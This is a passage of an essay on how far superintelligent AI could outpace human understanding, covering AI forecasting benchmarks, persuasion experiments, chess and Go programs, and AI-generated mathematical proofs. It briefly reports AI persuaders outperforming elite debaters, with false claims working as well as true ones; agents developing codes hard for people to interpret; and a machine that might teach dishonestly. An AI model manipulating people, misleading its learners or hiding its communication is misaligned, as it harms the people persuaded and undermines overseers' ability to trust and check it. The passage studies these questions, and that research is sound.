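The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar, testable argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI will far outperform people at relatively few real-world tasks. In many others, they think, chance produces an "irreducible error", and people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest, or at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the human forecasters work in teams with simple tools.

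Researchers often grade forecasts by the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. If an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, someone who forecasts 70 percent will score 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, which is the irreducible error because no other forecast does better on average. But "70 percent" depends on what the forecaster knows, and someone who has seen an unpublished poll might reasonably say 95 percent. So nobody can calculate how close people are to the limit, and the best test is to see whether anything can forecast better than they do.

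Until recently, AI could not forecast as accurately as the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.101 for the best language model in its sample and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. By July 2026, the institute had reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

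Good Judgment disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its criticisms are specific. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams. The institute itself warns that its comparison grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems largely copy market prices. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

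Metaculus, a forecasting site, avoids the first problem by having professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same new questions. It compares the combined forecasts of ten professionals with those of the ten best AI systems. A score below zero means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' average score per question against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
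| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In the spring analysis, Metaculus found that the professionals' lead across 99 questions could easily have been luck. The same was true of the even smaller lead in Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Even so, four individual professionals finished ahead of every bot in the summer.

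So far these results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because the bots have caught up with trained people without clearly passing them. But a system on its way to surpassing people would also match them for a while, and the bots closed nearly all of the gap in about a year. The change between spring and summer 2026 was too small to show whether they are still improving. If they stay level with the professionals for several years while improving at other tasks, that will be good evidence that this task has a low ceiling.

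A comparison of forecasters with market prices gives another reason to think that the ceiling may be close. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026), checked 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecaster median, against the market prices that came with the questions. After allowing for the number of comparisons, it found that none of them clearly beat the price. But *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) repeats one company founder's report that an AI system turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. If many systems could do that reliably, market prices would be far from the limit. A single success could be luck, or skill at spotting a few badly priced bets, and people are more likely to hear about the founders who won.

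### Persuasion

Barak and Edelman doubt that a superintelligence would be much better than people at manipulation. They say that anyone who has tried to talk a child out of a toy, or a dog out of a bone, knows how little an advantage in intelligence can help. In recent experiments comparing AI with people who are good at persuasion, AI has done much better than this argument suggests.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports studies in which people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight paid hours to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more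 than a neutral chat did, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. None of the 275 people who acted as persuaders in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at each point in their old conversations. The AI still led them by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write messages of human length at human speed. Normally it answered almost at once with about 294 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. Across the groups, opinions moved more when persuaders made more factual claims, and false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones.

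So the AI's advantage here came from quantity, and it did not need arguments that the debaters could not have understood or thought of. Superhuman speed seems to have made nearly all the difference in these conversations, although Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it makes none in most areas. When the researchers asked people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

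Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about self-interest, which is harder to test. In another of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) likewise found that language models wrote more effective donation appeals than people did. But many people enjoy giving to charity, and £1 is not much to lose. Narayanan and Kapoor had said that even giving up £20 for charity is little evidence that AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

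AI that only gives advice may have no such effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. On average, people gave the charity £25.80 after talking to a chatbot, £28.30 after talking to another person and £30.40 if they had talked to nobody. These differences could be due to chance, although people found the chatbot more trustworthy and more convincing than the human advisers. The chatbot had instructions to advise people, not to persuade them. When the researchers asked it directly how it would split the money, it gave everything to charity all 20 times, but in conversation it usually suggested about the same amount as the human advisers.

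These results count against the claim that skilled people are near the limit of persuasion, at least in short text conversations. They don't show whether AI could get people to do things that would seriously harm them. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain may make some of a person's reactions unpredictable even to a superintelligence, which would make precise, long-term control of that person harder. But a persuader can still shift the average opinion of thousands of people without knowing how any one of them will react.

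### Problems that take too long to solve

Some problems involve no chance but still take too long to solve. A salesman planning a round trip through 10 towns has 181,440 routes to choose from. With 20 towns, he has about 60 million billion. Good methods skip most of the routes, but in many such problems the work still multiplies as the problem grows. If each extra item doubles the work, a machine a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items in the same time, because 2<sup>20</sup> is about a million. As with weather forecasts, the gain grows only with the logarithm of the improvement.

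Mathematicians have proved that for some problems, the time any method needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the problem. One example is working out who will win at chess, if the board and the number of pieces can grow without limit.

A superintelligence could still do better than people at hard problems, but how much better would vary. If a human dispatcher's routes are already within 3 percent of the shortest possible, perfect routes would save at most 3 percent. In chess the gap is much larger. No computer has worked out perfect play from the opening position, yet a program on a laptop easily beats the world champion. We therefore can't tell how much a machine could improve on human answers just from how hard it is to find a perfect one.

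### Chess endings that nobody can explain

Computers can play chess perfectly when only a few pieces are left on the board. They use *endgame tables*, which list every possible position with up to seven pieces, over 400 trillion in all, and the result of best play from each. To build one, a program starts with every checkmate position. It then finds the positions in which a player can checkmate in one move, and next the positions in which the opponent cannot avoid allowing that. It keeps working backwards until it finds no more wins.

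In some chess endgames, one player can force checkmate but needs more than 500 moves. Most of those moves seem purposeless to strong human players. The endgame table lists the winning moves but contains no explanation for them, except that the program examined every alternative.

The researcher David Manheim and the writer Gwern disagreed online about what such endings imply about superintelligence. Manheim suggested that a superhuman chess program still plays chess, so people can watch its games and mostly see what it is doing. Gwern answered that the endgame tables are "just plain inscrutable". He thinks that when a table shows a forced win in 50 moves, any feeling that we understand it is largely an illusion. The win is a brute fact about all the possible continuations taken together. There is probably nothing more for any mind to understand, just as there is no deeper reason for the value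 of the billionth digit of pi.

Manheim replied that the chess endgame tables come from exhaustive search, which is different from intelligence. He thinks the difference matters because there are vastly more possible viruses or tiny machines than chess endings, too many for anyone to search through. A superintelligence that could find good designs by insight might do things that people cannot understand. But if good designs can be found only by search, like endgame wins, the search would take too long even for a superintelligence.

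Another participant suggested that the endings might have an elegant explanation that no machine has yet been clever enough to write down. Some of them may, but a counting argument shows that not everything can have a short description. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> strings of *n* binary digits, and fewer than a thousandth as many strings that are more than ten digits shorter. So fewer than one string in a thousand can have a description that saves more than ten digits. Most strings cannot be described much more briefly than by writing them out. Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, draws on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's work to imagine a world in which the shortest description of any event is the event itself. Intelligence could not exist there, because there would be no laws to discover.

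The endgame tables are not random in this sense, since a short program can generate all of them. But someone can understand that program without knowing why a particular move wins, so a fact can have a short description but no short explanation.

If Gwern is right that no mind could understand these wins, a superintelligence would understand them no better than people do. Both could look up the winning move, but they could explain why it wins only by going through the alternatives. But if an ending had an explanation with, say, 10,000 exceptions, a superintelligence with enough working memory might grasp it, while a person would see only a list.

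Barak and Edelman imagine an AI chief executive whose strategy can be explained only by an enormous tree of moves and countermoves. They doubt that such strategies would work outside games, and simple arithmetic supports their doubt. If a win takes 500 exact moves and accidents spoil 1 percent of moves, the chance of completing all 500 without an accident is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or less than 1 percent. A strategist could adapt after each accident, but only if the position was still recoverable. Long plans of this kind are therefore most useful where the rules are exact and nothing happens by accident, as in chess, computer code and mathematics.

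### Engineering, biology and mathematics

These limits are strongest where people need a detailed forecast of something they cannot control or keep measuring, such as next season's weather, and probably elections and wars several years away. In these fields, a superintelligence might know little of importance beyond what well-informed people could know.

Engineering is different because engineers can choose what to build, and mostly choose things that behave predictably. They can also correct errors as they arise. A thermostat keeps a house at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather, and a pilot can fly through turbulence that nobody could have predicted. A superintelligence would not have to predict the path of every ion in a battery to design a better one. Exact optimisation may be infeasible for large designs, but nothing suggests that human designs are close to the best possible ones.

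In biology, molecules move at random, yet cells behave in much the same way each time, and a drug can work in millions of people. Researchers can also run experiments when theory can't answer a question, though they are often limited by time. A treatment meant to slow ageing might have side effects that appear only after decades, and a cleverer researcher might still have to wait for them. But there could be a lot of room for better ideas about which treatments to try.

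Mathematics has no accidents or measurement errors. Some truths may have no short proof, and some searches are too long for any machine, but human mathematicians were evidently not near these limits. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) says he changed his mind about AI forecasting partly because AI systems had begun to solve important open problems in mathematics. A superintelligence could get very far ahead of people in mathematics, and how much of its work they could follow would depend on how many of its results had proofs short enough to learn.

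## What people have learned from systems that outperform them

Machines already beat every human at chess and Go, and in 2026 they began to settle famous problems in mathematics. People in all three fields study the machines' work, which gives us some direct evidence of how much of it humans can follow.

### Chess ideas that people lacked

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, taught itself chess without seeing any human games. McGrath and colleagues (2022) report in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that they detected many human chess concepts in its neural network after training, so a machine can evidently develop some of our ideas without learning them from us.

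In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lacked. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks usually start with a human concept and search for it. That method would not find concepts people lack, so Schut and colleagues started from AlphaZero's choices.

AlphaZero's network evaluates a position by converting the board into a series of long lists of numbers. Schut and colleagues searched two of the network's layers, one of which produces a list of 16,384 numbers. They represented a concept as a list of weights, one for each number. To find how strongly a position shows the concept, you multiply each number by its weight and add up the results.

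AlphaZero picks its moves by exploring many possible continuations, and the record of this search shows which ones it preferred. Schut and colleagues looked for weights that gave the preferred continuation a higher score than the rejected ones at every move:

*v* · *z*<sup>+</sup><sub>*t*</sub> > *v* · *z*<sup>−</sup><sub>*t*</sub>

Here *v* is the list of weights, and *z*<sup>+</sup><sub>*t*</sub> and *z*<sup>−</sup><sub>*t*</sub> are the network's numbers *t* moves into the preferred and rejected continuations. Many sets of weights would work, so they chose the one with the smallest total, ignoring minus signs. This makes most weights zero and keeps the concept simple.

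Suppose a network produced only three numbers: (2, 5, 1) in the preferred continuation and (2, 1, 1) in the rejected one. Only the middle number differs, so the method would put all the weight on it. The concept would be whatever that number tracks, such as how freely a bishop can move.

Schut and colleagues used positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. If an idea explains such a disagreement, the program probably learned it late. The method still produced many familiar concepts, and others that fitted only a single position, so the researchers filtered the results.

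The researchers tested whether each concept was teachable using an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the finished program's move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained this version on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. They kept the concept only if the earlier version improved faster than it did when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which ruled out 97.6 percent of the concepts.

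To test whether a concept was new, the researchers derived one set of basic patterns from the network's response to grandmasters' games and another from its response to AlphaZero's own games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's patterns reproduced the concept's weights more accurately than the human ones did. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts. Only 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original concepts passed both filters.

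Four grandmasters, all of whom hold or have held world championship titles, then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. Each player first attempted 12 or 16 puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

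| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(Schut and colleagues print the last change as 6 points, but their own counts work out at 9.)

Together the players solved 25 percent of the puzzles before the lesson and 47 percent after it. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did the same on three and got worse on two. Some of the best players in the world still missed more than half of the puzzles after the lesson, but they had seen only four worked examples of each concept and had limited time.

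Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. With so few puzzles, an easier set in the second round could explain much of any one player's improvement. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other puzzles, so the players may have learned mainly to look for strange moves. The study shows that people can probably pick up some of AlphaZero's new ideas, but not what share of them, because the filters had already selected concepts that another program could learn.

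In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster, one of the best players in the world, missed an idea that a club player can follow once it is explained. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the middle of the board. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward, where a black pawn can advance and attack it, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The detour weakens the defences around Black's king by drawing the pawn forward, even though it looks like a waste of time. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a bishop and a knight worth six in total, and stand better. White would be losing if the pawn were still on its original square.

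The general concept behind the puzzle is harder to describe. Schut and colleagues suggest that it involves using immediate threats for long-term purposes, but they admit it isn't clear what its examples have in common. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward. If that wasn't luck, the player learned to use an idea that nobody has put into words. Following the idea in the full sense would also require knowing why it works.

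A study of another chess program suggests that some of what these networks compute may be further from human thinking. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tried to detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, in a network that plays at grandmaster level. Their accuracy reached 85 percent in the early layers but was only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper ones, which contribute more to the network's good play. The deeper layers may contain concepts that people don't have, or they may just drop information that is no longer needed once a move is nearly selected.

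### Go before and after AlphaGo

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion at Go. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would make its most famous move, the 37th of the second game, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022). A year later, a stronger version beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by three games to none. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (Gobet and Sala, 2019) quotes his reaction: "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

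Professional Go players have left detailed records of their games, so researchers can check whether their play got closer to that of superhuman programs. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues used the superhuman program KataGo to grade more than 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They compared the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after KataGo's choice. For example, if KataGo's move gave a 55 percent chance and the human's gave 52 percent, the human's move lost 3 points and scored 97 out of 100.

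The average quality of human Go play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of superhuman programs in 2017. The rise showed that players had been well short of the human limit, even though teachers, books and professional competition had brought little improvement in all that time.

Players had apparently learned something they could use in new positions, beyond memorising the programs' moves. When Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40 percent of moves that matched KataGo's choice, they found that the remaining moves had improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though by then 99 percent of games no longer followed any sequence of moves in the records. Players replied better when an opponent departed from the program's recommendations, and they began to leave the well-known openings earlier. Shin and colleagues looked only at the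 first 60 moves of each game.

*Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that helps show whether the programs caused the improvement, which the timing alone doesn't prove. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. The review also reports that the overall improvement levelled off at about two percentage points per move in less than two years, and that younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

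Even a two-point difference adds up, because a professional makes about 30 of the first 60 moves. The levelling off is harder to interpret. Players may have learned all they could, or they may have learned the easy part and need more time or better explanations for the rest. The age difference somewhat supports the idea that players who grow up with the programs will get further.

### What Elo ratings say about distance

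Players' ratings make the programs' lead look enormous. The Elo system, which chess and Go players both use, turns the difference between two ratings into an expected result. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, that player's expected share of the points is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>).

The two versions of AlphaZero in the chess study were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one should score about 61 percent against the weaker. A player with a 400-point lead should score about 91 percent. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human Go player has ever passed 3,900, while DeepMind reported a rating of 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero. On those figures, the best human player in history should win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

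Nobody has played enough games to test that. People would lose practically every time, so such a program can only be rated by playing other programs. AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Ke Jie by 89 games to 11, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 360 points. Adding up gaps like this gives an estimate of the total gap between people and the program, but the estimate is only as reliable as the assumption that strength against programs carries over to games against people.

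Even a perfectly accurate rating says who will win, and not how much more the winner understands. Suppose that Ann and Bob play a game made up of separate points, and that Ann has a 55 percent chance of winning each one. Her advantage in skill stays the same, but her Elo lead depends on the length of the game:

- If a single point decides the game, she wins 55 percent of games and leads by about 35 Elo points.
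- If they play 101 points, she wins about 84 percent and leads by about 290.
- If they play 1,001 points, she wins more than 99.9 percent and leads by about 1,250.

A game of Go often lasts more than 200 moves, so a program could build a large rating lead over people by playing each move slightly better. The same lead could also come from ideas that people will never grasp, so we can't tell from the rating whether the gap in understanding is modest or qualitative.

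Another way to measure the gap between people and programs is by how much of a handicap a person needs. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes an official match between KataGo and the world's strongest professional, ten years after AlphaGo's victory. Shin needed a handicap because people can no longer compete with the top programs on equal terms. An anonymous summary, *World Go Champion Shin Jin-seo Defeats AI KataGo in Handicap Match*, reports that he won two games to one. In the last game he started with two extra stones on the board and won by 11.5 points. He also had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move.

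With a two-stone handicap and much more time, the best human can beat a program that he would almost certainly lose to otherwise. That makes the gap seem smaller than the ratings do, but it doesn't show that the gap has narrowed since 2016. Today's professionals would probably do better against that year's AlphaGo than Lee Sedol did, but the programs have kept improving too.

### Mathematics in 2026

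Unlike a winning move in Go, which comes without an explanation, a mathematical proof is supposed to show why a result is true, so people who can read it should be able to follow it as well as use it.

The best-documented example of people following an AI system's proof concerns a question the mathematician Paul Erdős asked in 1946: if you place *n* points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A ten-by-ten square grid with unit spacing has 100 points and 180 such pairs. Erdős conjectured that even in the best arrangements, the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its general-purpose models had found arrangements in which the number of pairs grows faster than he conjectured.

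Park (2026) recounts in *Automation Without Understanding* that nine mathematicians published a companion paper on the day the proof was announced. They had checked, simplified and improved the argument, and put it into terms that other mathematicians could use. They must have seen the proof before the announcement, so we don't know how long this took, but it was probably weeks rather than years. Park is calling for more funding for mathematicians, and uses the episode to argue that a proof becomes knowledge only when a community has the training to absorb it.

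The new proof relied on class field towers, a tool from algebraic number theory that people had developed over a century for other purposes. Experts could therefore follow the argument once they saw how the model had connected two existing subjects. People understood it before a computer could check it fully. Park describes one attempt to translate it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The attempt failed because Lean's libraries lacked the necessary number theory. Another team succeeded only by assuming two of the deepest results without proof.

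*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. The solution came with a translation into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, called it "apparently settled" the same month, though its formal evaluation was still going on. A check in Lean can show that a proof is correct even if no one understands why the result holds.

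A proof in Lean can also be far longer than its ideas require, so the length of a machine's first answer can be a poor guide to how much there is to learn. Suppose a machine's first version ran to ten million lines and a tidier one to 50,000. At ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, a person would need more than nine years to read the first and about 17 days to read the second. Understanding the proof might take less time than that, because a mathematician would skip routine steps that Lean spells out, or more, because someone who read every line might still miss the main idea.

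A very short proof would be a better test of human understanding. A few pages can take an expert weeks to work through, but they don't take a lifetime to read. If specialists couldn't follow such a proof after long study, the cause would have to be its ideas. That would be much better evidence for a qualitative gap than a file too long to read. In the unit distance case, people could understand the answer to a question they had failed to solve for eighty years.

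The number of results could raise another difficulty. Pierucci and colleagues mention that automated proof search has also settled several of Erdős's other problems and proved dozens of conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. If machines produced a thousand papers a year and a specialist needed two weeks for each, one person would take about 38 years to get through a year's output, while a hundred people could finish in less than five months. Each paper might then have someone who understood it, though nobody would know them all. Still, separate results are easier to divide among people than a single long argument.

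A proof can be easy to follow even if a machine did a vast amount of work to find it. According to Pierucci and colleagues, OpenAI used about ten thousand cooperating AI agents, which exchanged millions of messages, to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. No person could read all those messages, but most of them presumably concerned ideas that failed, and someone who wants to know why the result holds needs only the argument that worked.

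### Easy and hard cases for learning from machines

Games and mathematics are good subjects for learning from a machine. The rules of Go don't change while a player is studying them, anyone can replay a position a thousand times, and it is clear who won. Mathematical results have to connect to definitions that people wrote, or nobody would recognise them as answers to their questions. Someone learning about an economy from a machine, by contrast, would have only one economy to observe and might wait ten years to find out whether a piece of advice was any good.

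The people who learned from these systems were also unusually skilled. The grandmasters in the chess experiment belong to the top 0.004 percent of ranked players, and the nine mathematicians who worked on the unit distance proof included a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. A superintelligence might open up subjects that have no human experts, and the people learning from it would then start out knowing much less.

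In one respect, though, the chess and Go players had a harder task than people would have with a superintelligence. AlphaZero can't talk, so the grandmasters had to guess the reasons for its moves. Schut and colleagues suggest that they might learn more if they could try their own moves and see how the program responds. A superintelligence could also explain its ideas in words. If it explained them well, people might learn more from it than the players learned from the programs, at least in subjects where people can form the necessary concepts.

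### Representations with no human counterpart

Pierucci and colleagues think that language models may use some concepts that people can't form. They call these xeno-representations, from the Greek word for foreign, and define them as whatever a model distinguishes and uses in its computations that people can't adequately relate to their own concepts.

Pierucci and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that many such things could exist. Suppose part of a network consists of ten switches, each on or off, so that it has 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible states. They count any collection of states as a property, such as all the states in which the first switch is on. There are 2<sup>1,024</sup> such collections, a number with 309 digits, and most of them have no description much shorter than a list of their members. If the switches were dials that could take any value, there would be more properties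 than finite descriptions, so some properties would have no finite description.

This argument proves very little about AI. It applies equally to a thermometer, since there are more collections of temperatures than descriptions, but nobody thinks a thermometer has concepts beyond our grasp. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of these properties mean nothing to the model. As they say, whether a trained model uses any that people can't understand is an empirical question.

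The paper's main proposal is a way to look for xeno-representations. Researchers can often locate a pattern inside a network, measure when it is active, and change it to see how the output changes, without knowing what the pattern means. A good candidate for a xeno-representation would appear reliably in many contexts and have a definite effect on the model's behaviour, but every attempt to describe it in human terms would fail or keep changing. In one of the paper's examples, all of which are hypothetical, the same pattern responds to a deceptive promise, a surprising chord at the end of a piece of music, and an exception that changes the meaning of a law. A person might call this "an expectation that turns out wrong", but the model's grouping might be more exact.

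So far, researchers have mostly found familiar concepts inside language models. Pierucci and colleagues reply that methods that search for familiar concepts would be expected to find them. That is a fair point, though the chess study partly avoids the problem because it started from AlphaZero's preferences. But failing to describe a pattern is weak evidence that nobody ever will. Park recalls a small network that learned to add numbers on a kind of clock, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Researchers who took it apart found that it turned the numbers into angles and added them by rotation, using mathematics that no one had taught it. The network would have seemed alien to someone who didn't know that mathematics, but the researchers did, so they could say exactly what the network was doing.

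Smell is still a partly unresolved case. Pierucci and colleagues describe a neural network that maps scented molecules by how similar they smell. The map also predicts how the noses and brains of distantly related animals respond. People have few words for smells and may have no name for a given direction on the map, but they can use it to make predictions and find which molecules lie close together. This gives them some understanding, though less than a chemist would want.

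People may be able to follow a machine's discoveries even if the machine used alien concepts to make them. The OpenAI model that worked on Erdős's problem produced an argument in terms of existing number theory, whatever patterns it used internally. A xeno-representation would limit human understanding of the world only if the explanation required that concept and no combination of human concepts could replace it.

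The way developers train AI systems could make that more likely. Language models start from human writing, but Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents learned to cooperate by developing codes that worked almost perfectly and were hard for people to interpret. In other experiments, agents that began with human language drifted away from it when their training rewarded only success at a shared task. If future systems learn more from each other and less from us, their ideas may be harder to teach us than those we have learned so far.

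## How long it would take people to catch up

In Conitzer's milder picture, people might need a few generations of working together to reach the machine's level. Whether they could do it in that time depends on how much the machine has found, how far teachers can condense its findings, and how fast it finds more. Learning a result usually takes much less time than finding it, but if the machine is still working, people also have to learn its new results.

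### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a machine has done as much research as a human expert would do in 10,000 years. Learning the results from a teacher takes a hundredth as long as doing the research, so one person could learn it all in 100 years of full-time study. Every year the machine does another 1,000 years' worth of expert research, which adds ten years to the time that person would need.

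Ten specialists who divided the new material among themselves would only keep pace with it, and the backlog would never shrink. Twenty specialists could spend half their time on new results and half on the backlog, which they would clear in ten years. If *W* is the work the machine has done and *r* the work it adds each year (both in expert-years), *c* is the compression and *N* the number of specialists, the time they need is

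*T* = (*W*/*c*) / (*N* − *r*/*c*),

as long as *N* is greater than *r*/*c*. Here that is 100 / (20 − 10) = 10 years.

By then the specialists would together have learned material that would take one person 200 years to study, but each would know only a twentieth of it. No single person could learn all of it, because even the original material would take 100 years, which is longer than a career. The gap would still count as modest, since people could follow the machine topic by topic.

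With these numbers, catching up would take "a few generations" only if the number of specialists were just above the number needed to keep pace. Ten or fewer would never catch up, eleven would take 100 years, twelve would take 50, and sixty would take two. The range of team sizes that would need generations would be wider if the backlog were much larger relative to what the machine adds each year.

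The other numbers matter too. If teaching compressed the work only tenfold, the machine would add 100 learner-years of material annually, and people would need 200 specialists to clear the backlog in ten years. If the compression stayed at a hundredfold but the machine's output doubled every two years, twenty specialists would reduce the backlog from 100 learner-years to about 89 in the first two years. After that, the machine would add material faster than they could learn it, and the backlog would grow.

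People also retire and take their knowledge with them. If the twenty specialists' ages are spread evenly over 40-year careers, they have been learning for 20 years on average, so together they know at most 400 learner-years of material. The machine's work exceeds that total after 30 years. From then on, people would have to add a specialist every two years to avoid falling further behind.

The example holds only if people can learn everything the machine has found, which they couldn't if cognitive closure put some of it out of reach. Specialists would also have to be able to divide the material freely. If one topic took 15 years to learn because each part depended on the one before, adding specialists wouldn't shorten that time. Finally, the machine would have to teach honestly. If it left out an important result or gave a misleading explanation, the specialists might believe they had caught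 up when they hadn't.

### The burden of knowledge

The specialists in the example start learning the machine's results on the first day, but real people first have to learn what earlier people found. The economist Benjamin Jones argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2008) that this takes more effort as knowledge accumulates.

People can respond by studying for longer or by learning a narrower subject, and Jones found signs of both in 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and it rose in all 36 technological categories he examined. Among people who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at that patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. Inventors who worked alone also became less likely to switch fields between patents, which Jones interprets as a 6 percent increase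 in specialisation per decade.

The microprocessor is one of his examples. Ted Hoff had the original idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither of them really knew how to turn their design into a working chip. According to a history that Jones quotes, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did.

People seem to deal with a difficult field mainly by learning a smaller part of it. Jones estimated the knowledge behind a patent by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Inventors with more knowledge behind their patents worked in larger teams and switched fields less often. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. Yet the average age at first patent was about 29 in 31 of the 36 categories. Jones's explanation is that people choosing careers avoid fields that demand much more training unless the rewards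 are higher, so they specialise instead.

The evidence about age is weaker than the rest. Jones found birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and that quarter was not a random sample. Teams may also have grown for other reasons, such as cheaper travel and communication. But the trends fit the experience of people who have tried to reach the front of a scientific field.

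The age at which people start inventing also rises slowly. At 0.66 years per decade, it would increase by less than seven years in a century. But that rise came from human research, and a machine might do a century's worth in a year. In Jones's model, the economy keeps growing because the number of researchers keeps increasing, even though each contributes less. A machine's output could easily grow faster than the number of people available to study it.

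### Better explanations

Better explanations may shorten the time people need to catch up. Olah and Carter (2017) argue in *Research Debt* that researchers often publish ideas without working out how to explain them well, so every later reader has to spend extra time understanding them. They call the accumulated lack of good explanations *research debt*. Since one author may have thousands of readers, a better explanation can save far more time than it takes to produce. Suppose 10,000 students each need 100 hours to understand a badly explained theory. If an author spent 5,000 hours finding an explanation that takes only 60 hours to understand, the students would save 400,000 hours in total.

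Olah and Carter point out that a good explanation often changes the idea itself, and that finding one can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. Few people are paid to do this work. A superintelligence could presumably do it with little effort, in which case people might learn its results faster than they have ever learned from each other.

But a machine's output can also be much longer than the human version. Anthropic's Claude took 11 days to turn a 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean (Udinmwen, 2026, *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*). Machines can also add new material in large batches. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026) discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released at once.

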